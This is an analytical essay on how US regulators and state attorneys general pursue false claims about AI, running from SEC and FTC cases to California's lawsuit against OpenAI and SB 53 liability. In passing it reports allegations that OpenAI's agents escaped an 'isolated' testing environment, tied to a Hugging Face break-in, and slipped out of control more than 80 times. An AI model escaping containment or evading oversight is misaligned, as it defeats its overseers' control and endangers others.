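US regulators punished false claims about AI before any of these AI laws took effect. In March 2024, two investment advisers that had lied about using AI, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its drive-through ordering system. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the vast majority of orders needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine because of the company's finances.

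The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, took action against DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025, the commission accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when tests showed it was 53% accurate.

None of these companies was a frontier developer, and the claims were unusually easy to disprove. A regulator can count how many orders a person handled, but it would have more trouble proving that a safeguard was not "robust". US courts often dismiss such words as "puffery", meaning praise too vague for anyone to rely on.

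States have since brought broader cases against OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Altman on 1 June 2026, and its claims include fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office bases its allegations about the defendants' public statements on "personal knowledge" and all others on "information and belief". A state can prove what a company told people by saving the page, but it usually needs the company's own records to prove that the statement was false.

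The break-in at Hugging Face gave states another reason to compare OpenAI's statements with its conduct. In a multistate letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that the testing environment it called "secure and isolated" was secure or isolated. Unlike "robust", that description is specific enough for one escape to disprove it.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight, while leaving out or removing safeguards that it gave its public models. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI admitted to that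 figure. The other claims are so far only allegations, and OpenAI says it takes misalignment seriously and has cooperated with the attorney general. According to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, the company also points to its published technical reports and the safeguards it has strengthened.

### No public action on GPT-5.3-Codex

No authority appears to have acted publicly on the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex by early December 2026. In February, the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was investigating the Hugging Face incident and monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. That could include the complaint, but the office did not mention it.

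The November lawsuit is about OpenAI's testing and the attacks that followed, not the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The state's lawyers sued under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and the caption doesn't cite SB 53 or any other AI law. SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices and lawyers can use it to enforce other laws. A court could therefore consider whether OpenAI had to follow its framework. For now, the attorney general's silence is weak evidence about the Codex complaint. His office announced its investigation of the break-in, but it may not announce every investigation, and it may have decided that the break-in made a stronger case.

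### Whether liability makes statements truer or vaguer

A penalty for lying should make specific statements more believable, as in Grossman's model, where buyers can trust a seller's claims because the penalty deters false ones. But it also gives a company a reason to make fewer specific statements. If Ostrel promises to review dangerous conversations "within an hour", a court can check that against the company's records, but a promise to review them "promptly" is much harder to prove false.

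Early evidence suggests that liability makes promises vaguer. Anthropic wrote a less detailed compliance document for SB 53 and left the detailed promises in its voluntary policy. It may have had other reasons for keeping two documents, but a law that punishes companies for breaking promises they write themselves clearly gives them a reason to write cautiously. SB 53's penalty is probably too small to worry a large developer by itself. If Ostrel thought it had a 10% chance of breaching a promise once, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000. Bad publicity and a lawsuit that exposes internal records would probably worry it more.

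Lawsuits can also make companies less forthcoming. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages, and refused to detail every incident it knew about. A company that expects a state to quote its admissions in a complaint has good reason to admit as little as possible. But a court can order a company to produce records that journalists and researchers would never see.

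Liability probably makes companies' factual statements more accurate, provided that the law specifies what to report and somebody checks it. A company that must publish the results of its risk assessments by release day cannot comply by promising to be careful, and it risks a penalty if it invents the results. SB 53 specifies to some extent what companies must report, but it doesn't require an independent audit.

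Gallagher suggests learning from accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also reports an objection from Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to set the best technical standards. This is a good argument against fixing capability thresholds in law, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to publish plain facts, such as when staff first used a model, which tests they planned and which ones they ran.
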